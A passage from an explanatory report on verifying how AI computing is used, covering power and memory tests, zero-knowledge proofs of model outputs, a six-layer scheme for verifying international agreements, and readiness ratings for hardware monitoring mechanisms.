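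Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation. According to Ansari, programs that combine several measurements have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested these programs against an operator that disguises its work, and no published study reports how often detection by power use raises false alarms. The auditor also has to trust whoever installed the meter and confirm that the building has no other power supply.

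Memory tests could show that a server has no room for a hidden model. The auditor fills the server's memory with random data, then asks for pieces at random and times the replies. Cankaya estimates that a server can read its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. If the operator had moved the random data elsewhere to make space, the replies would be too slow. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a device on the network can distinguish the memories of two neighbouring servers this way.

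### Proofs of computation

A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator prove that a committed model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights. The auditor can check the proof on any computer and doesn't need a trusted cluster or a signature from the operator's chip. The auditor still needs the tap's hashes to confirm that a customer received that answer.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation a proof takes. Cankaya cites a system called ZKML that needed roughly an hour on 128 processor cores, and a terabyte of memory, for a model with 81 million parameters. A later system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on a single NVIDIA A100 GPU to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. The same GPU can run the pass itself, about 5 × 10^13 operations, in well under a second.

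Sampling makes this more practical. At 803 seconds each, 300 proofs would take one GPU 2.8 days and 3,000 would take four weeks, and several GPUs could share the work. The leading models are much larger, but Cankaya reports that zkLLM's proving time grows roughly with the square root of model size. If that continued far beyond the sizes tested, a model 100 times as large would need about ten times as long, or 2.2 hours for each proof.

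These systems also calculate with whole numbers, whereas AI chips use rounded decimals, so the proved answer can differ slightly from the one the customer received. Reproducing the chip's exact rounding inside a proof is an open problem. The standard systems require the operator to disclose the model's architecture, although researchers have begun to remove that requirement for simpler networks. Cankaya treats improved proofs as a possible replacement for the isolated room.

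### Six layers for an international agreement

Baker and colleagues combine many of these methods in a 2025 proposal for verifying agreements between states. It covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Each of its six layers is meant to provide evidence of compliance without the others:

| Layer | What the auditor would examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips' own records of their work | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
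| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals, compared with declared work | They need separate trusted clusters and new sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie convincingly |
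| National intelligence | Information from agents, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries can't easily check it |

Only the chip layer relies on chips to report accurately on themselves, so the other five could still work if someone stole an attestation key. If each of the six layers had an independent 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But the layers aren't entirely independent. Taps and sensors may both depend on the same trusted clusters, and one government may be able to both intimidate its whistleblowers and coach the staff whom inspectors interview.

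Baker and colleagues say the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance soon. They expect a determined state could get around the three technical layers until the remaining research progresses substantially.

### How ready the parts are

Ansari surveyed 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and rated each on a four-point scale: deployable now, near-term, needing research and development, or speculative. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no new fundamental research. The ratings for monitoring were:

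| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | Deployable now |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI work |
| Classifying work from usage data | Deployable now if the operator cooperates, near-term if it tries to evade detection |
| Identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing | Near-term |
| Counting operations inside the chip | Needs research and development |

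Many of the mechanisms that can be deployed now depend on records that the cloud provider keeps. An auditor can use these records to check an AI company that rents its servers, but a company that owns its data centre keeps the records itself, so they are not independent evidence. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, describes four levels of assurance, which require different parts of this toolkit. At the second level, ordinary attestation with an outside verifier would already help find mistakes. At the third, the verifier would also need an independent list of servers and endorsements from an outside inspector. The fourth level is meant to catch even a well-resourced cheat, and would need shared custody and evidence that doesn't depend on the chip's signature.

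Purpose-built chips are unlikely to arrive by late 2027, when Brundage and colleagues thought the fourth level might be ready. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that widespread use would take another four years. If they started in January 2027, widespread use would come between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. An auditor who wanted the highest level of assurance in 2027 would have to get it from existing chips, supplemented by guards, taps and recomputation.
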